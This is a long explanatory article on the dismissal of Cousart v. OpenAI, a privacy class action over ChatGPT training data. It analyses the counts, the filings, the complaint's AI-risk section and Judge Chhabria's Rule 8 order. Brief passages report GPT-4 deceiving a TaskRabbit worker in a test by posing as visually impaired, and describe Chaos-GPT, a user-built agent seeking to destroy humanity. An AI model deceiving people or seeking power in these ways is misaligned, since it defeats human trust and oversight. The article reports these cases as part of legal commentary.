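# The 2024 dismissal of the Clarkson privacy suit against OpenAI (Cousart v. OpenAI)

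## What was the lawsuit about, and who brought it?

*Cousart v. OpenAI* was a proposed class action in which internet users accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training ChatGPT on stolen personal data. Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, reported for Reuters that the case was brought in 2023 by Clarkson Law Firm, a California firm with a public-interest focus, and Morgan & Morgan, a very large personal-injury firm. The two companies denied the claims. On 24 May 2024 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in a two-page order that criticized the 204-page complaint for its length and digressions, but he let the plaintiffs file an amended one.

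OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with Microsoft as its largest financial backer. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by processing a vast quantity of existing text. Much of that text comes from the open web, where people have written a good deal about themselves and each other. The *Cousart* plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft over personal information. They brought no copyright claim, unlike authors and newspapers who have sued the same companies for copying their work.

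A civil case in an American federal court starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they think the defendants did, which laws that broke, and what they want from the court. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It remains a "proposed" class action until a judge agrees that they may represent the others, which had not happened in *Cousart*.

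A defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end the case on the complaint alone, before anyone gathers evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. The dismissal of *Cousart* therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had taken anyone's data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard *Cousart*, stated the usual test in February 2024 in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by writers. Under that test, dismissal is proper only if the complaint lacks a recognised legal theory or enough facts to support one. The court also quoted Rule 8, the federal rule that a complaint must contain a "short and plain statement" of the claim. A judge who grants the motion can add leave to amend, meaning permission to file a corrected complaint.

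### Two kinds of data

In two lawsuits, lawyers filed at least three complaints about the same conduct before Judge Chhabria ruled. Morgan & Morgan's complaint of 5 September 2023 (the September complaint) opened the case that became *Cousart* and is the shortest guide to what the plaintiffs alleged. Morgan & Morgan's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) objects to two practices, which affect different people and raise different legal problems.

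One allegation was about web scraping, in which a program visits page after page and copies what it finds. According to the lawyers, OpenAI had secretly used scraping to take private conversations, medical data and information about children from "hundreds of millions of internet users." This group could include people who had never opened ChatGPT. Any one member would also struggle to show that a particular post of theirs had gone into the training data, since OpenAI has not published the data behind GPT-4.

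The other practice is collecting what people type into ChatGPT, or into Microsoft products and third-party websites with ChatGPT built in. These people had chosen to use a product, so the argument is mostly about consent. The lawyers contended that OpenAI's disclosures were not conspicuous, and that the companies used the data in ways that went well beyond industry standards and what they had told users.

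### The eleven claims

The September complaint had 11 counts, each a separate legal claim. They were:

- violation of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the federal wiretap law;
- violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law;
- violation of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's wiretap law;
- violation of California's unfair competition law;
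- negligence;
- invasion of privacy;
- intrusion upon seclusion, a related privacy claim for highly offensive prying;
- larceny and receipt of stolen property;
- conversion, which is the civil wrong of taking or using someone else's property;
- unjust enrichment;
- violation of New York's consumer-protection statute.

The wiretap counts fit the second kind of data. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant intentionally intercepted the contents of a communication without the required consent. The federal statute normally requires only one side's consent, while California requires everyone's. Under the federal statute, a party to a conversation also generally can't be liable for listening to it, which is probably why the September complaint accused Microsoft of intercepting people's exchanges with ChatGPT, where OpenAI is the other party, and accused OpenAI of intercepting exchanges in Microsoft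 products that include ChatGPT. The complaint also made an allegation about conversations on third-party sites.

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with hackers in mind. A plaintiff must show that the defendant accessed a computer without permission, or exceeded the permission it had, and caused a loss by doing so. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*, a summary of Clarkson's earlier suit, describes how the plaintiffs applied the law to ChatGPT. They argued that users gave OpenAI limited access, and that OpenAI exceeded it by collecting their data, especially metadata, as they used ChatGPT and its plug-ins on other sites.

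The most ambitious claim is receipt of stolen property, which requires the plaintiff to prove that someone stole the property and that the defendant received or kept it knowing it was stolen. The claim depends on personal information being property, even when its owner has posted it in public. "Our data is our property," Timothy Giordano, a partner at Clarkson, said in Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy*, the announcement of the earlier suit. Other lawyers were more guarded. Yannella and Dickens (2023), in *OpenAI Class Action Likely to Increase Scrutiny of Webscraping and Data*, told clients of the firm Ballard Spahr that the case rested partly on novel theories about people's rights and economic interests in publicly available personal information. If a court accepted those theories, a good deal of ordinary scraping might count as theft.

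To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a legal duty of care, breached it, and caused them harm. Plaintiffs suing AI developers have struggled to establish that duty. Loeb & Loeb's *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) records that the court dismissed the negligence claim in that case, with leave to amend, because the plaintiffs had not alleged a duty that OpenAI owed them. That claim concerned books, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company owes a duty to people whose personal data it collects, but the *Cousart* plaintiffs would also have had to show that OpenAI owed them a duty.

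### From the June suit to *Cousart*

The litigation began on 28 June 2023, when Clarkson filed *P.M. v. OpenAI* (the June suit) in the same court. The 16 plaintiffs, identified only by their initials, put potential damages at $3 billion. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) explained the initials by citing death threats against plaintiffs in other cases involving the same defendants. The complaint had 157 pages and 15 counts, and included a long passage on the dangers of AI to society and human survival. Clarkson announced that the suit covered adults and minors, users and non-users, and that it was "adding more plaintiffs every day". According to Law360's *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al*, the case went to Judge Trina Thompson.

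On 5 September Morgan & Morgan filed *A.T. v. OpenAI* on behalf of two plaintiffs, A.T. and J.H. Ten days later the court docketed a voluntary dismissal of the June suit. The plaintiffs had dropped the case themselves, and no judge ruled on it. The 16 plaintiffs reserved the right to file again, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023).

The plaintiffs in *A.T.* later replaced the September complaint with a much longer one, which Judge Chhabria dismissed. It had 13 plaintiffs, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*. *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers* (Hughes, 2024) identified the people suing as software engineers, an occupation the class they hoped to represent did not share.

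| | June suit | September complaint | Dismissed complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | 3:23-cv-03199 | 3:23-cv-04557 | 3:23-cv-04557 |
| Filed | 28 June 2023 | 5 September 2023 | Apparently by early February 2024 |
| Plaintiffs | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Length in pages | 157 | 121 | 204 |
| Law firms | Clarkson | Morgan & Morgan | Both, by May 2024 |

### Was the June suit "refiled"?

The plaintiffs are often said to have withdrawn the June suit and refiled it as *A.T. v. OpenAI*, which is close to right as a description of the text. The September complaint opens with the same paragraphs as the June one, beginning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, and most of its section headings are identical. Its 11 counts are the June suit's 15 in the same order, minus three Illinois claims and one for failure to warn. It also omits a separate section about children. One footnote gives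 27 June 2023 as the date the lawyers last visited a website, the day before Clarkson filed and ten weeks before Morgan & Morgan did.

Calling the September complaint a refiling of the June suit is wrong, or at least premature. A different firm filed it, and only that firm's lawyers appear on the cover. Neither A.T. nor J.H. matches any of the 16 sets of initials in the June suit. A refiling would also normally come after the first suit had ended, but the June suit was apparently still pending on 5 September. Observers at the time treated the two as separate cases. IAPP's *Lawsuit accuses AI tech companies of illegal data scraping* (2023), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, describes the new suit as "similar to" Clarkson's, and Law360's *T. et al v. OpenAI LP et al* lists it under a "new suit" headline.

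The Clarkson firm later joined the *Cousart* case. By May 2024 its managing partner, Ryan Clarkson, was calling the plaintiffs "our clients" and promising an amended complaint. It is unclear when the firm joined. Brittain credits both firms with bringing the case in 2023, which could mean that Clarkson joined before the end of that year, or that Brittain was loosely counting the June suit as part of the same litigation. It is also unclear whether the 13 plaintiffs in the dismissed complaint included any of the original 16.

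It is also unclear why the case changed its name. Lawsuits are normally named after the first plaintiff listed, so a new first plaintiff would be enough to explain the change. The initials A.T. don't match the surname Cousart, which suggests that A.T. did not simply give up anonymity. The lawyers had acknowledged in both 2023 complaints that they might need the court's permission to keep their clients' names private, but any link to the name change is a guess.

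### The motions to dismiss

OpenAI and Microsoft each moved to dismiss the longer complaint. In its motion, which Law360 reported on 9 February 2024, Microsoft mainly argued that the plaintiffs had described something that supposedly happened to hundreds of millions of people without showing that it had happened to them. In passages quoted by PC Gamer, Microsoft's lawyers objected that the plaintiffs never identified which of their private information Microsoft had improperly collected or used, or any harm they had individually suffered. "Plaintiffs cannot state a claim based on the hypothetical experiences of others," the lawyers wrote. They argued that this omission alone required the court to dismiss every claim.

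This is close to an argument about standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In the quoted passage, though, Microsoft's lawyers call it a failure to state a claim. The underlying point matters more than that difference, and it seems fair, particularly against the scraping allegations, because a plaintiff who typed something into ChatGPT can at least say what it was. OpenAI made a similar argument in its own motion.

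The plaintiffs opposed both motions in early March. They argued that their complaint explained the basis of their allegations clearly and in detail. They also disputed the suggestion that people who post online have given their words away. They argued that OpenAI had never told anyone it was harvesting the internet, so nobody's use of the internet could count as "a gratuitous donation to OpenAI".

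The companies added two arguments in their reply briefs. The first, reported in Mealey's (2024), *Microsoft, ChatGPT Say Class Suit's UCL, Privacy Claims Over ChatGPT Training Fail*, was that it would be unprecedented to hold a company liable for training AI on what hundreds of millions of Americans had posted online. The second concerned California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff sue over business conduct that another law forbids. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of any such law. They also repeated that the plaintiffs had not shown an injury, which the statute also requires.

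Judge Chhabria granted the motions to dismiss on 24 May (Mealey's, 2024, *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder*) without deciding whether any of the 13 plaintiffs had a valid claim. Microsoft's lawyers had also attacked the complaint's tone, calling it 198 pages (204 by the judge's count) of "doomsday hyperbole about AI as a threat to civilization".

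## What did the complaint say about the dangers of AI?

In their 2023 complaints, Clarkson and Morgan & Morgan warned about the possible end of civilization before they discussed personal data. Both complaints open with Stephen Hawking's 2016 prediction that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization, and perhaps the last. In the next paragraph of Morgan & Morgan's September complaint, the lawyers wrote that humanity had to choose between two roads, one to prosperity and the other to "civilizational collapse". They mentioned stolen data in passing, but did not explain what the lawsuit was about until the third paragraph.

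The risk allegations in the dismissed complaint may have differed. Brittain reported that that complaint included more than three pages on copyright, although the plaintiffs brought no copyright claim.

### How much of it was about risk?

Both 2023 complaints have a section called "Risks from Unchecked AI Proliferation". In the September complaint it runs from page 30 to page 49 of 117 numbered pages, about a sixth of the document. In Clarkson's June complaint it takes up about an eighth. The tables of contents give these approximate lengths, in pages:

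| Subject | June complaint | September complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy violations | 4 | 4 |
| Misinformation, targeted attacks, sex crimes and bias | 4 | 4 |
| Malware | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | 1 |
| Benefits of AI after a pause | 2 | 3 |
| Whole risk section | 19 | 20 |
| All numbered pages | 150 | 117 |

A page count is a crude measure. Only five pages argue that AI threatens human existence, and the four on privacy belong in a privacy suit anyway, but the count leaves out several paragraphs on catastrophe in the introduction. Microsoft's phrase "doomsday hyperbole" would be a wild exaggeration if applied to the whole of either 2023 complaint, though these figures don't show how fair it was to the longer one that Microsoft was attacking.

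### The dangers the lawyers described

The five pages on existential threat consist mostly of quotations. The lawyers claimed in the heading that the "International Community Agrees" about the threat, but much of the material under it doesn't show agreement that AI might end humanity. For example, they cited a prediction by Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, that bad actors would use AI and cause real damage. They also cited the Italian data protection authority's temporary ban on ChatGPT over privacy and age checks.

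OpenAI's own statements are more useful to the plaintiffs because they bear on what the company knew. Citing a LinkedIn post about GPT-4, the lawyers quoted OpenAI's warning about "Emergent Risky Behavior", the possibility that more powerful models will develop new abilities, such as making long-term plans and accumulating power and resources. They also quoted Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend). Leike had publicly asked whether it was wise to "scramble" to build language models into the whole economy.

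Most of the other pages deal with more immediate harms. ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor, Jonathan Turley, of sexually harassing a student, and had cited a news article that did not exist. According to the lawyers, people were using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to make sexual images of children, and ChatGPT could help criminals write malware that keeps changing its own code to avoid detection. Some of their examples had no connection to OpenAI. A Russian group's ransomware attack on the Costa Rican government, for instance, happened months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

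The page on autonomous weapons is the weakest. Its main link to OpenAI is Chaos-GPT, a program that an anonymous user built on GPT-4. Its goals included destroying humanity, and it searched the internet for weapons of mass destruction. The lawyers wrote that it did this of its own "volition", even though the user had designed it to be destructive and power-hungry.

In the paragraphs about the two plaintiffs, A.T. and J.H., the lawyers mentioned only one danger of AI besides the use of the plaintiffs' data, which was that it could someday make software engineers like them obsolete. The lawyers did not allege that malware or weapons had harmed either plaintiff.

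### Four claims and their sources

The lawyers presented a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a perfect example of the company's "open disregard" for catastrophe. Altman had said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The wording matches the report they cited, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in* (Weinberger, 2015). But Altman made the remark on stage in June 2015, when he was head of the startup investor Y Combinator, six months before OpenAI was announced. At the same event he suggested President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, Galef (2015) took the talk as a sign of concern about safety.

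Altman was also probably joking, at least in part, as Shin (2023) wrote in Fortune. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* gives a fuller version in which he said that AI would "sort of" lead to the end of the world. The lawyers did keep the second half of the remark, which people often leave out when they share it online, according to Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*. But their accurate quotation was still misleading, because the 2015 date appears only in a footnote and a reader of the main text would assume that Altman was talking about OpenAI's business. Better evidence was the statement Altman signed in May 2023, when he was running OpenAI, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The lawyers cited news coverage of that statement elsewhere in the complaint.

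The lawyers took their claim about expert opinion from a New York Times essay by the historian Yuval Harari and others. They compared AI to a plane and wrote that "over half" of surveyed AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of it "crashing and killing everyone on board". This overstated an already striking result. The essay, as quoted in the lawyers' own footnote, has "half". The outcome in the essay is also broader, since it includes both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive. And the experts were judging future AI systems, while the lawyers described OpenAI as already loading passengers. The quoted passage puts the number of people surveyed at over 700 but doesn't give the number who answered this question.

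Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make systems like ChatGPT possible, left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI in public. The lawyers quoted him, from a Forbes article, on "the existential threat of them taking control", which he had come to regard as serious and fairly close. The quotation supports the claim that a leading expert was alarmed, but not the lawyers' preceding statement that experts expected such dangers "without immediate legal intervention", because it isn't about the law. The lawyers also called Hinton a "whistleblower" but identified no wrongdoing that he had exposed.

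The fourth claim is about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. In a footnote, the lawyers described a "troubling incident" in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and tricked the worker into thinking it was a person with a visual impairment. This happened in a test, and the headline of one article they cited ends with the words "OpenAI Test Shows", but the word "incident" suggests that GPT-4 did it in ordinary use. The difference matters in a suit about recklessness because a test that shows a model can deceive someone is also evidence that somebody was checking the model.

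### What the plaintiffs wanted

In announcing the June suit, the Clarkson firm said it aimed to protect privacy and property rights and to prevent "Existential Risks". Ryan Clarkson objected in the announcement that OpenAI and Microsoft had released a technology they admitted they did not fully understand. Miller (2023), in *ChatGPT poses 'catastrophic risk' for humans, US lawsuit alleges*, led with the risk allegations. Xie and Poritz (2023), in *Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up ‘vast amounts’*, noted the complaint's "sweeping language" but thought the suit was mainly about how OpenAI got its data.

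The allegations also supported some unusual requests. In the September complaint, besides damages, the plaintiffs asked the court to order:

- a pause on further commercial deployment until the products could follow "a code of human-like ethical principles" and the companies had paid people for their data;
- an independent "AI Council" of "thought leaders", which would approve uses of the products before the companies released them for those uses;
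- safety measures to prevent the technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others";
- disclosure of what data the companies collect, with a right for anyone to opt out;
- deletion of the data already taken or the algorithms built on it, or payment for the data;
- a fund, financed by a percentage of the products' gross revenue, that would pay class members "data dividends".

A judge could order disclosure or deletion without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. But ordering the council, the ethical code and the limit on intelligence would make sense only if the judge accepted much of the complaint's section on risk.

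The September complaint asked for a pause that would let companies keep building more capable AI systems, which is odd if those future systems pose the greatest danger. The lawyers wrote that leading experts agreed on the need to pause commercial deployment. They relied heavily on an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 and more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed. But the letter called for a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have left ChatGPT on the market and held up its successors. The complaint asked for nearly the reverse. It sought to stop commercial deployment but let research and development continue, because the lawyers thought the United States had to stay in the worldwide AI arms race. The June suit may have gone further. Xie and Poritz reported that the plaintiffs wanted to freeze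 development too, although Clarkson Law Firm's announcement mentioned only commercial use.

The lawyers called the pause temporary, but it is also unclear when it would have ended. Nobody in 2023 knew how to guarantee that a model would follow an ethical code, and the judge would have had to decide when OpenAI had done so.

### Did the danger matter to the legal claims?

Most of the claims formally included the risk allegations. At least eight of the 11 counts begin by incorporating paragraphs 1 to 266 of the complaint, which contain the whole risk section. The conversion claim therefore includes the allegations about Chaos-GPT, and their relevance there is hard to defend. But lawyers often draft this way, so the incorporation is little evidence of whether the danger was relevant to a claim. The plaintiffs had better arguments for its relevance to negligence, unfair competition and the injunction.

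In negligence law, how much care a company owes depends partly on what harm it can foresee. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft acknowledged their products were unpredictable and "may even evolve to act against human interests", yet kept feeding people's data to them. They wrote that this put the plaintiffs in a "zone of risk", a phrase from Clarkson's June announcement. The strongest version of this argument is that a company that believes it is building something dangerous should be especially careful about what it uses to build it, and that the statements by Altman and Leike are evidence of what OpenAI believed.

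The dangers the complaint described are hard to connect to its claims about data. If OpenAI had paid for all its training data, with everyone's consent, the scraping claims would disappear, but the threat from malware or autonomous weapons would be the same. The plaintiffs' complaint about their data would also be about as strong if ChatGPT were completely harmless. The duties listed in the negligence count all concern how the companies obtain, use, share and destroy data. A product's dangers are relevant to a claim for failure to warn, but Morgan & Morgan had dropped that claim and kept the risk section.

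The argument is stronger for digital cloning. The lawyers alleged that the companies had enough of people's data to copy their voices and likenesses, and that others could use the copies for fraud. This danger does come from the data, and it falls on the people the data describes. It could justify the pages on privacy and some of those on deepfakes, although a plaintiff would still have to show that the threat to them was more than a possibility.

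California's unfair competition law forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones. One test the lawyers quoted weighs the gravity of the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the company's conduct. The risk section, including its pages on AI's benefits, probably has its best claim to be relevant here, since a judge would have to consider both. However, the test is about harm from the practice being challenged. In this part of the complaint, the plaintiffs challenged OpenAI's collection of people's data without telling them, and did not mention the release of a dangerous product as another unfair practice.

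The *Cousart* plaintiffs may not have needed to argue that AI is dangerous to get their unfair practices claim past a motion to dismiss. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court in *Tremblay*, a copyright suit by writers, let an unfair practices claim go ahead in February 2024 on the assumption that OpenAI had used the writers' books to train ChatGPT for profit. The judge dismissed that claim in July because it overlapped with copyright law, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). A privacy suit like *Cousart* might not have had that overlap.

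A federal judge considering an injunction normally asks whether the plaintiff faces harm that money can't repair, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Money couldn't repair extinction, so the plaintiffs could argue that the judge should consider danger to the public when deciding on an injunction, even if that danger has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke the law.

But the plaintiffs would first have to prove a violation, and any court order should address that violation. If OpenAI had unlawfully intercepted people's messages, a judge could order it to stop and to delete them. A council that approves future uses of ChatGPT would address a different problem. The plaintiffs would also need standing to request that remedy, and a danger that everyone shares is a poor basis for claiming a personal injury. Except for cloning and privacy, the argument that the alleged dangers are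 irrelevant seems stronger.

In the complaint's risk section, the lawyers quoted a 2020 petition that asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to write rules for commercial AI. They quoted it as saying that "[courts] should immediately initiate a rulemaking". The square brackets show that the lawyers changed a word, and the original almost certainly named the agency, since courts don't conduct rulemakings.

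A plaintiff can avoid the relevance problem by suing over the danger itself. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, described a later suit of this kind in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The suit claimed defective products, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, and sought to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. State officials may be in a better position, because they can sue on the public's behalf without having been injured themselves. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), against OpenAI and Altman, is one such suit.

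## What did Judge Chhabria decide, and what did he say about AI risk?

Judge Chhabria dismissed the complaint because it was too long and cluttered for him to tell whether the plaintiffs had valid claims. He did not assess each claim separately, so he never decided whether the dangers of AI were relevant to negligence or unfair competition. He treated at least some of the allegations about AI risk as policy arguments that didn't belong in a federal court. No published account reports that he called them false, and he acknowledged that AI might raise serious concerns.

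Brittain's Reuters story quotes several passages from Judge Chhabria's two-page order. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin described more of it five days later in the National Law Review's *Lawsuits Against Web Scraping to Train AI* (2024). Their note doesn't name the case, but one of its quotations matches one in Brittain's story. The District of Hawaii's opinion in another suit, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), also quotes the order. The wording below comes from these and other published accounts, not from the order's full text.

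### What the judge wrote

Judge Chhabria apparently began by setting out the law on long complaints. According to ChainCatcher's *The judge dismissed the class action lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft* (2024), a short item on a cryptocurrency news site, he wrote that length alone is unlikely to justify dismissal, but that dismissal is appropriate when a complaint is very long and also contains a lot of irrelevant, distracting or redundant material. ChainCatcher is a weak source on American civil procedure, and its item misreports the judge's closing warning that he would dismiss another cluttered complaint as a "hope" that this will happen. But its account of the legal standard is probably right, because it matches the appeals court's decisions.

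Applying that standard, Judge Chhabria wrote that the complaint was "excessive in length" and that its "swaths of unnecessary and distracting allegations" made it "nearly impossible to determine the adequacy of the plaintiffs' legal claims". He objected to "irrelevant" asides, such as the "three-plus pages discussing copyright concerns" in a case with no copyright claim. He also objected to "rhetoric and policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts". According to the National Law Review, one example was a comparison of AI's risks to humanity with those of developing nuclear weapons.

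In his best-known sentence, Judge Chhabria conceded that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

Judge Chhabria gave the plaintiffs leave to amend their complaint. He warned that if the next version still concentrated on general policy concerns and irrelevant information in a way that obscured the legal claims, he would dismiss it with prejudice, meaning that the plaintiffs could not file those claims again. The lawyers could still have mentioned the dangers of AI, for example in a paragraph or two on what OpenAI knew about its products, as long as the claims were easy to find.

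Judge Chhabria's second warning probably worried the two law firms more. Before a few people can sue on behalf of a class, they and their lawyers have to show a judge that they will protect the interests of its other members. Chhabria wrote that, given how the plaintiffs had drafted this complaint, it was "unlikely that they or their counsel can be trusted" to do that. This was a prediction, not a ruling, because nobody had yet asked him to certify a class. But without a class, the suit would cover only the 13 plaintiffs instead of hundreds of millions of internet users.

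Ryan Clarkson of the Clarkson firm replied that "our clients are on the right side of this" and promised to amend "with the requested precision and brevity". In the quoted statement, he did not defend the passages the judge criticized.

### Rule 8 and the merits

Rule 8 requires a "short and plain statement" showing that the plaintiff is entitled to relief, so that defendants know what they are accused of. The Ninth Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court that reviews Judge Chhabria's decisions, upheld the dismissal of a "prolix, confusing" complaint whose author had failed to explain the basis for his claims. It quoted the Supreme Court's requirement that a complaint give the defendant "fair notice" of the claim and the grounds for it.

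A judge dismisses a legally insufficient claim under a different rule, Rule 12(b)(6). In *Cousart*, that would have meant deciding, for example, whether copying someone's public posts can count as receiving stolen property. If it can't, redrafting the complaint won't help. Under Rule 8, the judge asks whether a reader can find the claim at all, and the plaintiff can fix the problem by editing.

A court can dismiss a complaint under Rule 8 even if its claims have merit. The Ninth Circuit (2013) called the rule an independent ground for dismissal when it upheld the dismissal of a suit with 53 claims. The plaintiff had named more than a dozen supervisors without alleging that they personally took part in the violations.

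The two rules overlap because the Supreme Court has also read Rule 8 as requiring enough facts to make a claim plausible. A judge who cites Rule 8 may therefore mean that a complaint contains too few facts, but Judge Chhabria evidently meant that this one contained too much material. He wrote that it was nearly impossible to judge whether the claims were adequate, so he is unlikely to have found them inadequate.

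He therefore left the main legal questions open. He didn't decide whether scraping the web for training data was unlawful, or whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken any law by collecting what people typed into ChatGPT. He also didn't rule on Microsoft's argument that the plaintiffs hadn't shown any harm to themselves, and he didn't need to consider whether the warnings about AI were true.

### Where the Ninth Circuit draws the line

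The Ninth Circuit has no page limit for complaints. The court's most useful discussion of length is in *Hearns v. San Bernardino Police Department* (2008), which reviews the earlier cases. The table also includes *Cafasso v. General Dynamics*, a whistleblower suit the court decided three years later.

| Case | Length of complaint | Main problem | Ninth Circuit's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agnew v. Moody* (1964) | 55 pages | Far too long for a simple claim | Upheld dismissal |
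| *Schmidt v. Herrmann* (1980) | 30 pages | No identifiable claim | Upheld dismissal |
| *Nevijel v. North Coast Life* (1981) | 48 pages, plus 23 of attachments | Wordy, confusing and short on facts | Upheld dismissal |
| *McHenry v. Renne* (1996) | 26 pages of introduction in one version | Unclear who was accused of what | Upheld dismissal |
| *Hearns* (2008) | 81 pages, then 68 | Too much detail | Reversed dismissal |
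| *Cafasso* (2011) | 733 pages | Extreme length | Upheld refusal to accept the complaint |

The court has focused more on whether a reader can tell what the plaintiff is claiming, and against whom, than on the length of the complaint. An 81-page complaint survived even though a 30-page one failed.

*McHenry* is the closest of these cases to *Cousart*. The plaintiffs first stated their claims in two sentences that ran to 30 lines and didn't specify which of the 20 defendants were liable for what. When the trial judge told them to be clear and concise, they filed a longer complaint. The judge gave them one more chance and advised them to cut or shorten their 26-page introduction and connect their facts to their legal claims. They failed again, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint that it called "argumentative, prolix, replete with redundancy, and largely irrelevant". It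 also agreed with the trial judge that much of the complaint was "storytelling or political griping". *Bouari v. Brown*, a 2025 Rule 8 decision from the Southern District of California, quotes that passage.

Kimberlyn Hearns, a Black police officer, sued for race discrimination and retaliation. The trial judge dismissed the 81-page complaint under Rule 8 but allowed another attempt. The new version was 68 pages, mostly because its margins were narrower, and the judge dismissed the case for good. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that both versions had more detail than they needed, but that they were "coherent, well-organized, and stated legally viable claims". Each claim listed the defendants it was against. The defendants objected only that there were too many allegations, and hadn't identified any particular ones as immaterial.

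Judge Kleinfeld dissented from this part of the ruling in *Hearns v. San Bernardino Police Department*. He thought the important issue was whether trial judges could still apply Rule 8 and the court's own precedents.

### Was the dismissal justified?

Judge Chhabria's order fits these cases reasonably well, though it is a closer call than its tone suggests. The complaint was 204 pages long, two and a half times the length of the first complaint in *Hearns*. The judge also considered some of it irrelevant, an objection the defendants in *Hearns* had not raised.

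Other trial judges have been similarly strict. In *Gjovik v. Apple Inc* (2024), the same court, the Northern District of California, noted that an original complaint of more than 150 pages had broken Rule 8, and limited the plaintiff's next attempt to 75. *Order Dismissing First Amended Complaint with Leave to Amend*, from 2005, concerned a complaint full of newspaper excerpts, hyperbole and references to Victor Hugo, *The Merchant of Venice* and an unrelated train crash. The September complaint was drafted in much the same way, though its Hawking quotation and its reference to the ransomware attack on Costa Rica do concern technology.

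The plaintiffs had a respectable counterargument. If the dismissed complaint kept the layout of the September one, it had a table of contents, numbered paragraphs and a separate heading for each count, much like the complaint in *Hearns*. Microsoft understood the dismissed complaint well enough to argue that the plaintiffs had described other people's experiences rather than their own. The Ninth Circuit usually asks whether a reader can tell who is accused of what. Judge Chhabria's objection was slightly different. He wrote that he could hardly determine whether the claims were *adequate*, which might have been true even if he knew exactly what they were.

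But the drafting probably made it hard to judge whether the claims were adequate. Most counts in the September complaint incorporated hundreds of earlier paragraphs, so a judge would have had to search them all for the facts behind any one claim. If the lawyers used the same method in the longer complaint, a table of contents wouldn't have helped much.

An appeals court would probably have upheld the order, mainly because the judge gave the plaintiffs leave to amend. The Ninth Circuit (2016) set aside a Rule 8 dismissal, even though it agreed that the complaint broke the rule, because the trial judge hadn't considered a milder response. Leave to amend counts as one, but *Hearns* weakens this argument, because the panel there thought that even the first dismissal, which came with leave to amend, was a mistake.

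### Striking the passages instead

Judge Chhabria could have removed the offending passages and kept the case going. Rule 12(f) lets a federal judge strike "redundant, immaterial, impertinent, or scandalous matter" from a complaint, with or without a request from the other side. He could then have ruled on the privacy claims that month. The Seventh Circuit gave some support to an even simpler approach in a decision that *Hearns* quotes, saying that some complaints are "windy but understandable" and that judges should ignore the surplus.

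Striking parts of a complaint requires the judge to do the editing. Three pages on copyright would have been easy to remove, but the risk allegations would have been harder if they overlapped with the privacy material, as they did in the September complaint. The judge would have had to decide which parts supported a claim before cutting the rest, and the lawyers who wrote the complaint were in a better position to do that. The Tenth Circuit held, in a case that *Hearns* also cites, that it was not the trial judge's job "to stitch together cognizable claims" from a deficient complaint.

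For the plaintiffs, dismissal with leave to amend differed fairly little in practice from having the judge strike parts of the complaint. They had to make the cuts themselves, but they could choose what to keep. The dismissal delayed them and came with a public rebuke, but they kept all their claims.

### Did he call the warnings "distracting and irrelevant"?

Judge Chhabria is said to have found the allegations "distracting and irrelevant". He used both words, but not together in any published quotation. He called large parts of the complaint "unnecessary and distracting" and used "irrelevant" for asides, the reported example being the discussion of copyright. The phrase is a fair paraphrase of his opinion of the complaint's excess material, but it shouldn't be in quotation marks, and it is misleading as a description of his view of AI risk. He reportedly objected to the nuclear comparison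 as rhetoric or a policy grievance.

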